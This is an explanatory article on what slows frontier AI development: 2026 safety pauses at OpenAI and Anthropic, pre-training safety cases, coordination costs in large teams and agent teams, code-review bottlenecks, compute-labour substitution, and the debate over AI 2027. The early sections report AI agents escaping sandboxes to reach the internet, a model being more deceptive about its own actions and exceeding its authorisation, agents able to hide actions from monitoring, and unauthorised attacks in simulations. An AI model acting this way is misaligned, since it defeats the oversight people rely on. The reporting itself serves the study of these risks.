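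The separate August warning concerned critical cyber capabilities, which OpenAI defines as the ability to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a model with these capabilities during development, even if the company never plans to release it, so OpenAI could not leave this work until training was over. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models for this reason.

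On 18 August, OpenAI still had its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, along with many Astra workloads that did not yet meet the new security rules. It restarted a large run ten days later but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. Astra's release began 27 days after the warning. Some training may have continued during that period, so the 27 days are not a reliable measure of the time between the end of training and release.

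In September, a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the internet, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training after an 11-day pause.

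Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says that GPT-6.1 Astra was a different model from the one in that incident. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that tests showed it was more deceptive about its own actions than its predecessor and tended to exceed its authorisation. It had also become more persistent in completing tasks, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), which reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems described a trade-off between persistence and unauthorised behaviour. Training that makes a model more persistent may well also make it more likely to act without authorisation, so testers can't check only what engineers meant to change.

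The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning. GPT-6.2 Astra followed 50 days after the cancellation, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) does not give its training history. If GPT-6.2 Astra came from that base model, retraining, retesting and release took about seven weeks, or longer if OpenAI had started before the cancellation. A new pretraining run would probably have added months.

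### Anthropic's delays

In August, Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But it later suspended some tests that gave models internet access, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the decision, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

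UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continue during the delay and make up for part of it. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a run that starts six weeks later can use methods about 14 per cent more efficient. Anthropic's gain is likely to be smaller, because it has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security work. It will also extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January.

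Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research on making later models more capable. The wait adds at most two weeks to the next model's development, and it delays only the work that depends on the new model's help.

### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) would make some of these checks routine. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Developers of other safety-critical systems already use safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to developing AI systems as well as releasing them. OpenAI now wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before they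 continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It treats full safety cases as a long-term goal, because rigorous arguments about a model's behaviour become harder to make with each new level of capability.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure's serial steps. After the training team writes its case, a colleague looks for gaps in it and writes a dissenting report, and the team responds. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. The team can prepare some material early, such as evidence about sandboxes, but it cannot collect evidence about the model's behaviour late in a run until then. If each review took three days and the run had to stop for four of them, the reviews would add 12 days.

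Under the guidelines, a run would also pause automatically if nobody responded to an urgent alert in time. Mint reports that in the September incident, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours later.

The case for waiting rests partly on OpenAI's September pause, during which its own agents found escape routes. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

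In a simulation based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into off-limits systems in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. But in AISI's own simulations, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks. OpenAI's tests therefore did not establish whether Astra reliably stays within its limits.

The direct cost of investigating the July incident was small. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, and OpenAI's 2026 compute budget of about $50 billion averages more than $15 million every three hours. Monitoring costs more, because OpenAI estimates that it uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference being monitored. If monitoring had to share a fixed number of chips with a four-week run in which generating rollouts was the bottleneck, the run could take up to five or six days longer.

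OpenAI also says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. It wants common industry standards so that companies that test for longer do not fall behind faster rivals. Anthropic once committed to pausing if its models became more capable than it could control, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026. The blogger thezvi thinks the world can do without a release like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. The September pause may have slowed development more than the cancellation did. OpenAI could still build on GPT-6.1 Astra's base model after cancelling the release, but the pause stopped its researchers from training its most capable models or using them with tools for 11 days.

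## Coordinating many researchers and agents on one model

Hundreds of people at a frontier company may be working on improvements, but most reach users only as part of the next model. The changes have to work together in a single training run, and someone has to choose them before it starts. If the company doubles its research staff, it may get twice as many proposals, but the same few people have to choose among them, and the company does not get twice as many runs.

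### Merging changes into one run

Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, which draws partly on off-the-record conversations with leaders of AI laboratories, explains that post-training teams can add improvements more or less continuously, while pretraining teams have only a few large runs a year. A pretraining improvement has to be ready for one of those runs. If a company starts a run every four months and researchers finish improvements at random times, an improvement waits two months on average, and one that misses the deadline by a day waits almost four. Hiring more researchers puts more improvements into each run but doesn't shorten the wait.

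According to Interconnects, companies can easily add people to collect data or build evaluations, but adding people to make the final decisions on architecture and data seems impossible. At the most effective companies, the core modelling team stays small while the company grows. Separate teams handle work that needs no joint design, such as the model's character. Companies that get this wrong can do a lot of good research and still fail to combine it into a strong model, for instance because managers include a colleague's work just to give them a contribution.

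Changes can also interact, so testing them separately can greatly overstate what they achieve together. Twenty changes form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations, only a few of which a team can test.

Finding the cause of a fault also takes time. Suppose a trial run with 16 new changes goes badly because of one of them. Engineers can repeat the trial with half of the changes, work out which half contains the fault, and keep halving until one change is left. This takes four runs, one after another. Or they can start 16 runs at once, each leaving out a different change, which uses four times the compute but takes only as long as one run. The second method also works if two changes cause trouble only in combination, whereas halving can put them in separate groups, and then neither group shows the fault.

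Tülu 3, a post-training project at Ai2 with more than 20 authors, lasted from mid-July to 21 November 2024. The team evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints, most of them from experimental runs. About 80 per cent of the experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model and took less than a day. Another 19 per cent used a 70-billion-parameter model and took two or three days, and only a handful used the largest model, with 405 billion parameters. Computing power was the main bottleneck. According to Interconnects, more people can often speed up exploration in such projects, but it is tricky to manage them and combine their data while tracking many evaluations. Tülu 3 had about ten target evaluations, whereas frontier models have hundreds.

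### Brooks's law

Software engineers have met the same problem. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, concluded in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

He gave three main reasons. Newcomers need training, and the experienced staff who train them get less of their own work done in the meantime. Some tasks are indivisible, like a pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women take part. And communication grows faster than the team. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, a team of n people has

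n(n − 1)/2

communication paths. That is 45 paths for 10 people and 4,950 for 100. The headline of TeamDay's *Inside Gemini 3*, a third-party summary of an interview with a pretraining lead at Google DeepMind, puts the number of researchers at 200. If that is right, full coordination would require 19,900 paths.

Suppose each pair in a team has to talk for 15 minutes a week, and everyone works 40 hours. In a team of 10, each person spends just over two hours a week talking. In a team of 100, it is almost 25 hours. The team's total working time, after subtracting the conversations, is:

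| Team size | Hours left for other work, whole team |
|---|---|
| 10 | 378 |
| 40 | 1,210 |
| 80 | 1,620 |
| 100 | 1,525 |

Beyond about 80 people, each new member costs the team more time than they contribute.

A team can avoid most of this by limiting who has to talk to whom. Brooks recommended organising programmers like a surgical team, with a few specialised roles around a central one. If one of the 100 people coordinates and the others talk only to that person, there are 99 paths, and the team has about 3,950 hours a week left for other work. But the coordinator spends almost 25 hours a week in conversation, and in a team of 161 would have no time for anything else.

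Later research qualified the law. Tarek Abdel-Hamid simulated software projects in the late 1980s and found that adding people to a late project always raised its cost but did not always delay it further. In 2016, Ingo Scholtes and colleagues analysed 58 open-source projects with more than 30,000 developers and found that output per developer fell as teams grew. Economists call this kind of loss the stepping-on-toes effect. Total output can still rise when output per person falls, so larger teams can still be faster, but by less than their size suggests.

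### Whether AI agents avoid these costs

AI agents should need much less onboarding than new employees. A new copy of a model starts with the same abilities as the existing copies, and it can read their code, notes and experiment logs within minutes. A company can also run a thousand copies for a week and then stop them, which it can't do with staff.

Identical copies of an agent tend to make the same mistakes. If five independent reviewers each miss a fault 20 per cent of the time, all five miss it 0.03 per cent of the time (0.2^5). If the five are copies that overlook exactly the same faults, all five miss it 20 per cent of the time. Copies that read the same notes may also propose much the same experiments.

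Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested whether teams of agents do better than one agent with the same total budget of tokens. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, for a total of 260 configurations. In some teams, the agents worked independently and a program joined their answers. In others, they debated with each other, reported to a coordinating agent, or did both. The table gives the average success rate of a single agent and the relative change for the best and worst kinds of team:

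| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The average change over all tasks and kinds of team was −0.3 per cent. Financial analysis divides well, since one agent can read regulatory news while another studies company filings. In the Minecraft tasks, an agent has to make an object from materials it holds, and each step depends on the one before. A single agent could make a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. A team used up its budget on messages after giving one agent the recipe and another the inventory, which every agent could already see.

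Kim and colleagues also found a lot of overlap between the outputs of agents in the same team, with an average similarity of 0.41 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 means identical. From an analysis of the agents' working records, they report that independent agents amplified errors 17-fold, compared with about fourfold for teams with a coordinator. The effect on results was much smaller, with independent teams failing 63 per cent of tasks and single agents 53 per cent. Combining different models might reduce shared mistakes, but a small test on web research gave mixed results. Compared with teams that used only the stronger model, mixed teams that debated did 2 percentage points better on average, while mixed teams with a coordinator did 12.6 points worse.

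Teams generally stopped helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. Most of the models already exceeded that on software bugs, the tasks closest to AI development. Teams did slightly worse than single agents on the bugs, but this result is uncertain because each configuration attempted only 20. The study is also weak evidence about speed, because its teams had to share one agent's budget, whereas a company in a hurry could give every agent a full one. Four agents might then finish a financial analysis much sooner by splitting it, but they could still split almost none of the work in the Minecraft tasks.

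Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, applied Brooks's ideas to larger teams. They had teams of 1 to 32 agents, all running the model Kimi K2, build web applications such as an online shop and a library system. Agents used the fewest tokens each, on average, in teams of about eight, while the total kept rising with team size. This is weak evidence that eight is the best size, because an agent may use fewer tokens by doing less of the work.

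Their test of a surgical team is more relevant to development time. A coordinating agent divided the work among specialists, passed results between them and assembled the program. Compared with other ways of organising agents, this gave competitive quality for a similar number of tokens but took longer, probably because specialists had to wait for the coordinator to pass on the results they needed.

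### Review as the bottleneck

When agents write more code, people have more to check. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the main program. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

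By the end, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Some of this increase may have had causes other than AI. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that adopting AI multiplied output by 1.46.

The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The company kept up mostly by automating reviews:

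| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment grew roughly 1.7-fold, only a little faster than the number of reviewers. Each reviewer therefore did hardly any more detailed reviewing, and most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so lighter review caused no sudden drop in quality, though this measure can miss defects that appear later. AI-written pull requests also took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging than the same developers' other pull requests of similar size.

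Studies disagree about why. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8 per cent more rounds of review. He et al. found no increase in rounds, but about 9 per cent more comments.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. "Fleet operators", contributors who came to run many agents, already had less of their work reviewed in early 2024, before such tools were in use. Their rate was about 50 per cent then and later fell below 30 per cent. Companies may well review the private code for their frontier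 models more strictly.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the extra code further, to finished software. They compared more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. Developers who used autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents produced the following amounts, relative to what they would have produced without AI:

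| Output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every step towards a finished product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work that remains at later stages, such as reviewing changes and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace the other, and a value well below 1 means that each is of little use without more of the other. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, the result is

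Y = (½ × X^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of AI-assisted work, H is the human effort at the next stage, and both start at 1. If X rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, Y rises to 1.24. If X grows without limit, Y never exceeds 1.26. This resembles Amdahl's law, with human effort as the fixed part. If human effort doubles as well, an X of 2.8 gives a Y of 2.3.

The 30 per cent figure may understate the gain, because developers may now put more into each release. It also measures how often developers release software, which may differ from how long each product takes to make.

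Frontier developers may find it harder than other software companies to manage with lighter review. An ordinary software company can often reverse a bad change within minutes. But if a faulty change gets into a 90-day pretraining run and engineers notice it only at the halfway point, they may have to repeat up to 45 days of training. Developers therefore have a strong reason to check the final list of changes carefully, even if the run can't start until the few people who know the whole design have time to review it.

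## Whether more or faster AI researchers can make up for slow experiments

If AI systems took over all the work of researchers, engineers and reviewers at a frontier company, the time saved would depend on whether the effect was like having more researchers, faster ones or better ones.

In a hypothetical chain of ten experiments, each builds on the result of the one before. Each takes four days of thinking, coding and analysis and then three days of computing, so the chain takes 70 days.

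Additional researchers shorten the four days of work only if they can divide it. If they can't, they can still start other chains alongside this one, provided the company has enough chips. Researchers who think 50 times faster finish the work in under two hours, even if it can't be divided, but the computing still takes three days. Better researchers can also reduce the computing time by choosing experiments that make later ones unnecessary, getting the same answer from a smaller run, or finding methods that make every run more efficient.

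| Researchers | Length of the chain |
|---|---|
| As now | 70 days |
| Ten times as many, with work they can't divide | 70 days |
| 50 times faster | 31 days |
| Better, needing half as many experiments | 35 days |
| Faster and better | 15 days |
| Faster and better, with runs a third as long | 5 days |

Faster researchers can use some of their extra speed to design better experiments. A researcher who thinks 50 times faster than a person would have the equivalent of 150 days during a three-day run to plan a response to every likely result. Much of the disagreement is about how much this extra thinking would improve the experiments.

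### The slow-corporations argument

One thought experiment approaches the question from the other side, by asking how much a company would lose if its researchers were slower, fewer and worse. It compares three imaginary companies:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Nobody above today's median at frontier companies | Like a frontier company after rapid hiring | All as good as the world's 100 best |
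| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

All three companies can do the same total amount of computing, about 10 million chip-years. AutomatedCorp stands for a company whose AI researchers think 50 times faster than people. They have 10 million chips for one calendar year. Relative to their thinking speed, this gives them 50 years with chips that run 50 times more slowly, equivalent to 200,000 normal chips.

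The argument's author guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, because it brings the same 50-fold gain in time, a 50-fold increase in staff instead of a fivefold one, and a big improvement in staff quality. So AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and the author's best guess is 20 times.

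Anyone who expects little from automating AI research has to explain why slower researchers would hurt progress so much more than faster ones would help it. One possible explanation is that returns to more thinking start to diminish at about the level of today's companies. The author replies that aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than people could use the same reasoning to conclude, wrongly, that human speed would hardly help them. Without specific evidence that human researchers are near a limit, the author sees no reason to treat their speed as special.

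Several readers objected that SlowCorp would fail for reasons unrelated to its staff. It has 625,000 chips per researcher but only a week to use them, and a normal pretraining run takes longer than that. The author asks readers to ignore this and to imagine that SlowCorp's chips and networks are also 50 times faster. That makes the comparison fairer, but it also removes the serial bottleneck from it. A 90-day training run takes more than 12 of AutomatedCorp's 50 years, so it can do at most four in a row, the same number as NormalCorp. The argument may show that AutomatedCorp would learn much more from each run, but not that it could fit in more runs of that length.

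One reader suggested a version that gives every company the same 50 years and 200,000 chips, but SlowCorp's staff work only one four-hour session a year. They can therefore look at results and decide what to do next only 50 times. The reader expected this SlowCorp to achieve a lot more than the original one, though still much less than AutomatedCorp.

Another objection is that today's methods suit today's balance of people and chips. If AI companies had always had huge numbers of chips and almost no time, they would have developed pretraining runs that finish in a day and automated most of the search for good settings. A SlowCorp with those methods would do better than one that had to start with today's. The loss from having fewer and slower researchers would then be smaller, and so would the predicted gain from automation.

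Crowding weakens the argument less. Under a harsh penalty, in which output grows with the 0.4 power of the number of researchers, 50 times as many researchers would produce about five times as much (50^0.4 ≈ 4.8). AutomatedCorp would still have the 50-fold gain in speed, because making researchers faster requires no extra coordination.

### Whether experiments have to be large

The slow-corporations argument also depends on compute remaining useful as the ratio of chips to researchers changes. Its author points out that the compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, the image-recognition model that started the deep-learning boom in 2012. Both people and chips remained useful throughout, so research does not seem to require them in a narrow range of proportions.

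Critics reply that if progress depends on experiments near the size of the largest current models, the relevant count is how many of those a company can run. That number may not have risen at all, because the largest models grew along with the supply of chips. Some ideas may also be impossible to test on small models. For example, researchers could hardly have developed reasoning models by experimenting on GPT-2, which was too weak to learn the relevant skills.

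Developers still use Transformers and mixture-of-experts models, which were discovered using the small models of the past. The strongest form of this view is therefore clearly false, because it implies that such discoveries are worthless today. A weaker version, in which old gains last but new ones need ever larger experiments, avoids this problem.

A company could also aim for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^28, and run many experiments close to that size. Better methods would then have to make up for a thousandfold reduction in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that methods become three times as efficient each year. At that pace, making up the difference would take a little over six years, or less than four months if research went 20 times faster.

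The smaller target would also relieve the serial bottleneck, because the shortest efficient run falls from about two months at 10^28 FLOP to about two days at 10^25, according to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula. The plan fails if improvements found at the smaller size stop working at the larger one, or if the abilities the company wants appear only in bigger models. AI researcher Sholto Douglas has said that one reason to keep training big models is to catch methods that help at small scale but hurt at large scale.

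### What happens when labour grows and compute does not

How much AI can speed up any field of research depends on three things, according to Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*: the share of tasks that AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks. Economists often describe bottlenecks with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, the kind of formula used earlier for AI-assisted work and human effort. For AI research, it combines compute K and labour L into an amount of effective research effort, F:

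F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ sets how much compute counts relative to labour, and σ is again the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. They are complements if σ is below 1.

Take an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, with compute fixed at 1. Then ρ is −1, and the formula becomes

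F = 2L / (1 + L)

With L at 1, F is 1. Doubling the labour raises F to 1.33, and ten times the labour raises it to 1.82. However much labour the company adds, F never reaches 2. The result is very different at higher elasticities:

| Labour | Effort at σ = 0.5 | Effort at σ = 1 | Effort at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 900 times | 2.0 | 30 | 240 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

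The cap depends heavily on how far below 1 the elasticity is. At 0.8, also with equal weights, unlimited labour multiplies effort by 16. So compute and labour can be complements and still allow a large speed-up.

### Two estimates with opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. They assume that companies choose the cheapest mix of people and chips, which gives

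ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with an elasticity of 0.5 uses 1.4 times as much compute per employee. With an elasticity of 2.58, it uses six times as much.

This version's estimate was 2.58, which means compute and labour are strong substitutes. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies responded by using far more computing power per employee.

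In another version, Whitfill and Wu replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run near frontier scale. They calculated this as research compute divided by the compute used for training, times a factor x for how well small experiments predict large ones. If a run a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, x is 1,000. This version gave an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

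The answers differ because compute became cheaper while frontier-scale experiments became more expensive. Frontier models grew so quickly that the price of one experiment at their scale rose faster than wages.

This matters a great deal for theories of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI-made improvements lead to ever faster progress on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and Wu find that such an explosion is at least possible if the elasticity is above 1. If it is below 1, an explosion requires each improvement to make the next so much easier that human researchers alone would also have caused one, which they consider fairly implausible.

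Neither estimate is reliable, and the data on research compute are the weakest part. A news report put OpenAI's spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. But Denain and Wu's breakdown of the same year's budget suggests that over nine times as much went to experiments and other work as to the final runs of released models. Using the wrong ratio would change the estimated elasticity only if the true ratio varied over time. The problem is worse for the estimate based on frontier experiments, because a fixed ratio means that the number of these experiments never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

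The finding that compute and labour are substitutes also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it differently, their estimate of the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes. But an elasticity of 0.89 would hardly create a bottleneck in practice. With equal weights on compute and labour, 900 times as much labour would still multiply research effort by about 15.

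Taking the size of training runs into account changed the estimate completely. This favours the version based on experiments, because the estimate should not have changed if raw compute were the right input. Better records of how many large experiments companies ran each year would help decide between the two versions, as would a randomised trial that gave some research teams more chips and others more people. Whitfill and Wu plan to run trials to measure the elasticity.

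Neither version of the model accounts for how long a run takes, and both treat all labour as equal in quality and the factor x as fixed. If AI researchers learned to predict the results of large runs from smaller experiments than people need, x would rise, and the company could run more useful experiments on the same chips. The smaller experiments would also finish sooner.

### What AI researchers expect

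Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies were asked about a hypothetical scenario. In the scenario, 30 AI copies replace each employee at a company. The copies have the same skills as the employee but think 30 times faster, so the company has 900 times as much labour. It has enough additional chips to run the copies, and its compute for experiments keeps growing at the usual rate.

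The researchers' answers imply these speed-ups:

| Researcher | One past project | AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times for three years' worth of progress, about 3 times for ten years' worth |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 to 10 times |

Most of them said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips, so extra labour would not speed up progress enormously.

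In terms of Amdahl's law, this disagreement is about how much research time is spent waiting. If the copies' only advantage were thinking 30 times faster, a twofold overall speed-up would imply that 48 per cent of the original time went on things they could not accelerate. A tenfold speed-up would imply 7 per cent, and a twentyfold one under 2 per cent.

But the researchers also expected the copies to get more out of each experiment, and they disagreed even more widely about how much. One estimated that avoiding all bugs would speed up the experimental part of a project by 5 per cent, while two others estimated a speed-up of two to five times. Estimates of the speed-up from running experiments at smaller scale wherever possible ranged from 5 per cent to tenfold. Small experiments would gain most, because writing the code often takes longer than running them. Large experiments lose less time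 to bugs, since teams usually find the bugs in smaller runs first.

Forethought recruited the five interviewees through its interviewers' professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. Their answers can show that people with direct experience disagree, but the group is too small to establish which speed-up is most likely.

For Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers how far automation would get in the next five years. Four had worked on developing large language models at frontier companies or on leading open projects. Of the eight, two expected AI to help mainly with easier programming, four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two predicted that AI agents would write the code for experiments and run them from a description in plain language. One researcher called a productivity gain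 of 20 to 50 per cent an extremely optimistic upper limit for their own work.

All eight thought that coding and debugging would be easier to automate than forming hypotheses or interpreting results. Most also said that choosing what to investigate takes little time but largely determines whether a project succeeds. If they are right, automating the most time-consuming work first would make researchers faster before it made them better. Three added that AI agents might need so much compute that companies would rather use it for experiments and larger models. In Forethought's scenario, the copies have their own chips, so this conflict doesn't arise.

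### The dispute over AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors, in which AI systems rapidly take over AI research. The forecast behind it first estimates how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without more compute. It then divides that time by a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster research goes with the help of AI:

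| Milestone reached | Multiplier from then on | Human time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 3.4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – |

If each multiplier stayed the same until the next milestone, some 117 years of human research would take less than two.

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman (2025) doubts that research can speed up so much. He argues that multipliers this large require almost every part of the work to get faster, including collecting data, managing training runs and testing for safety. For a 250-fold speed-up, at most 0.4 per cent of the original work could stay at its old speed, which is about a day and a half in a development cycle that now lasts a year.

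The scenario already included a reply to this objection. Even if carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up at all, progress can still more than double if AI chooses experiments that each bring much more progress. Newman accepts that better experiments can partly make up for slow ones, but not in every one of the many different activities in AI development. He also expects AI to develop good judgement about experiments well after it can carry them out.

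Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, replied that Newman had misunderstood the milestones. The scenario defines a superhuman AI researcher as one that can do the whole job of the best human researcher, so no important task remains that only people can do. Newman had imagined 200 activities, with AI unable to speed up ten of them. Those ten made up 1 per cent of the work, which would cap the overall speed-up at 100 times. Greenblatt pointed out that AI systems only as good as people at those ten would still do them 30 times faster, which raises the cap to 3,000 times.

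In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman withdrew the objection for systems that have reached the milestones, but the broad definitions made him think that reaching them might take longer. He still found the large multipliers hard to believe, though he said this could be a failure of his intuition. One of the scenario's authors said the analysis already accounted for the bottlenecks, but stressed how uncertain it was.

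Greenblatt thinks Newman should have concentrated on compute. If a billion copies of each of the world's 1,000 best mathematicians worked at 1,000 times human speed, he would expect mathematics to advance more than 1,000 times faster, because it needs no experiments. AI research does need them, so the important question is how much more AI systems could learn from the same compute. He guesses that the best employee of an AI company uses compute ten times as well as the median one. If an AI system were ahead of the best employee by twice the gap between the best and the median, it would use compute 100 times as well as the best employee. He considers this extrapolation reasonable because he sees no sign of diminishing returns within the human range, but there is no direct evidence for it.

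In the invented 12-month cycle used earlier to explain Amdahl's law, running and testing take five months, so infinitely fast researchers would make the cycle 2.4 times shorter. If that machine time stayed fixed, a multiplier of 250 would require each cycle to bring about 100 times as much progress as before, and a multiplier of 2,000 would require more than 800 times as much. A hundredfold gain would therefore be about enough for a multiplier of 250 but far too little for one of 2,000. Without large enough gains, the AI researchers would have to shorten the runs. Greenblatt thinks the scenario's multipliers are too high, though he also thinks its estimates of human research time are somewhat too long.

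### Why new evidence may not settle it

Three months after his first post, Newman helped organise the workshop that Toner and colleagues report on. The report's co-authors include Thomas Larsen, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Greenblatt. Most participants with strong views expected either rapid progress to very advanced systems or slower progress that would level off much earlier.

They disagreed about more than whether AI could automate research. The report describes one possibility in which AI systems take over more and more of the work, but a given amount of compute yields too little progress to sustain the acceleration. Capabilities then level off early even though automation succeeds.

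Sceptics of rapid AI progress and people who expect it can both explain away evidence against their view. When frontier models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, sceptics could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected rapid progress could blame poor software tools. When AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, people who expect rapid progress see the start of an acceleration, but sceptics can answer that these tasks are unusually easy to specify and check, and that the remaining ones will be harder. If a bottleneck has not appeared yet, it may not exist, or the company may not have reached it.

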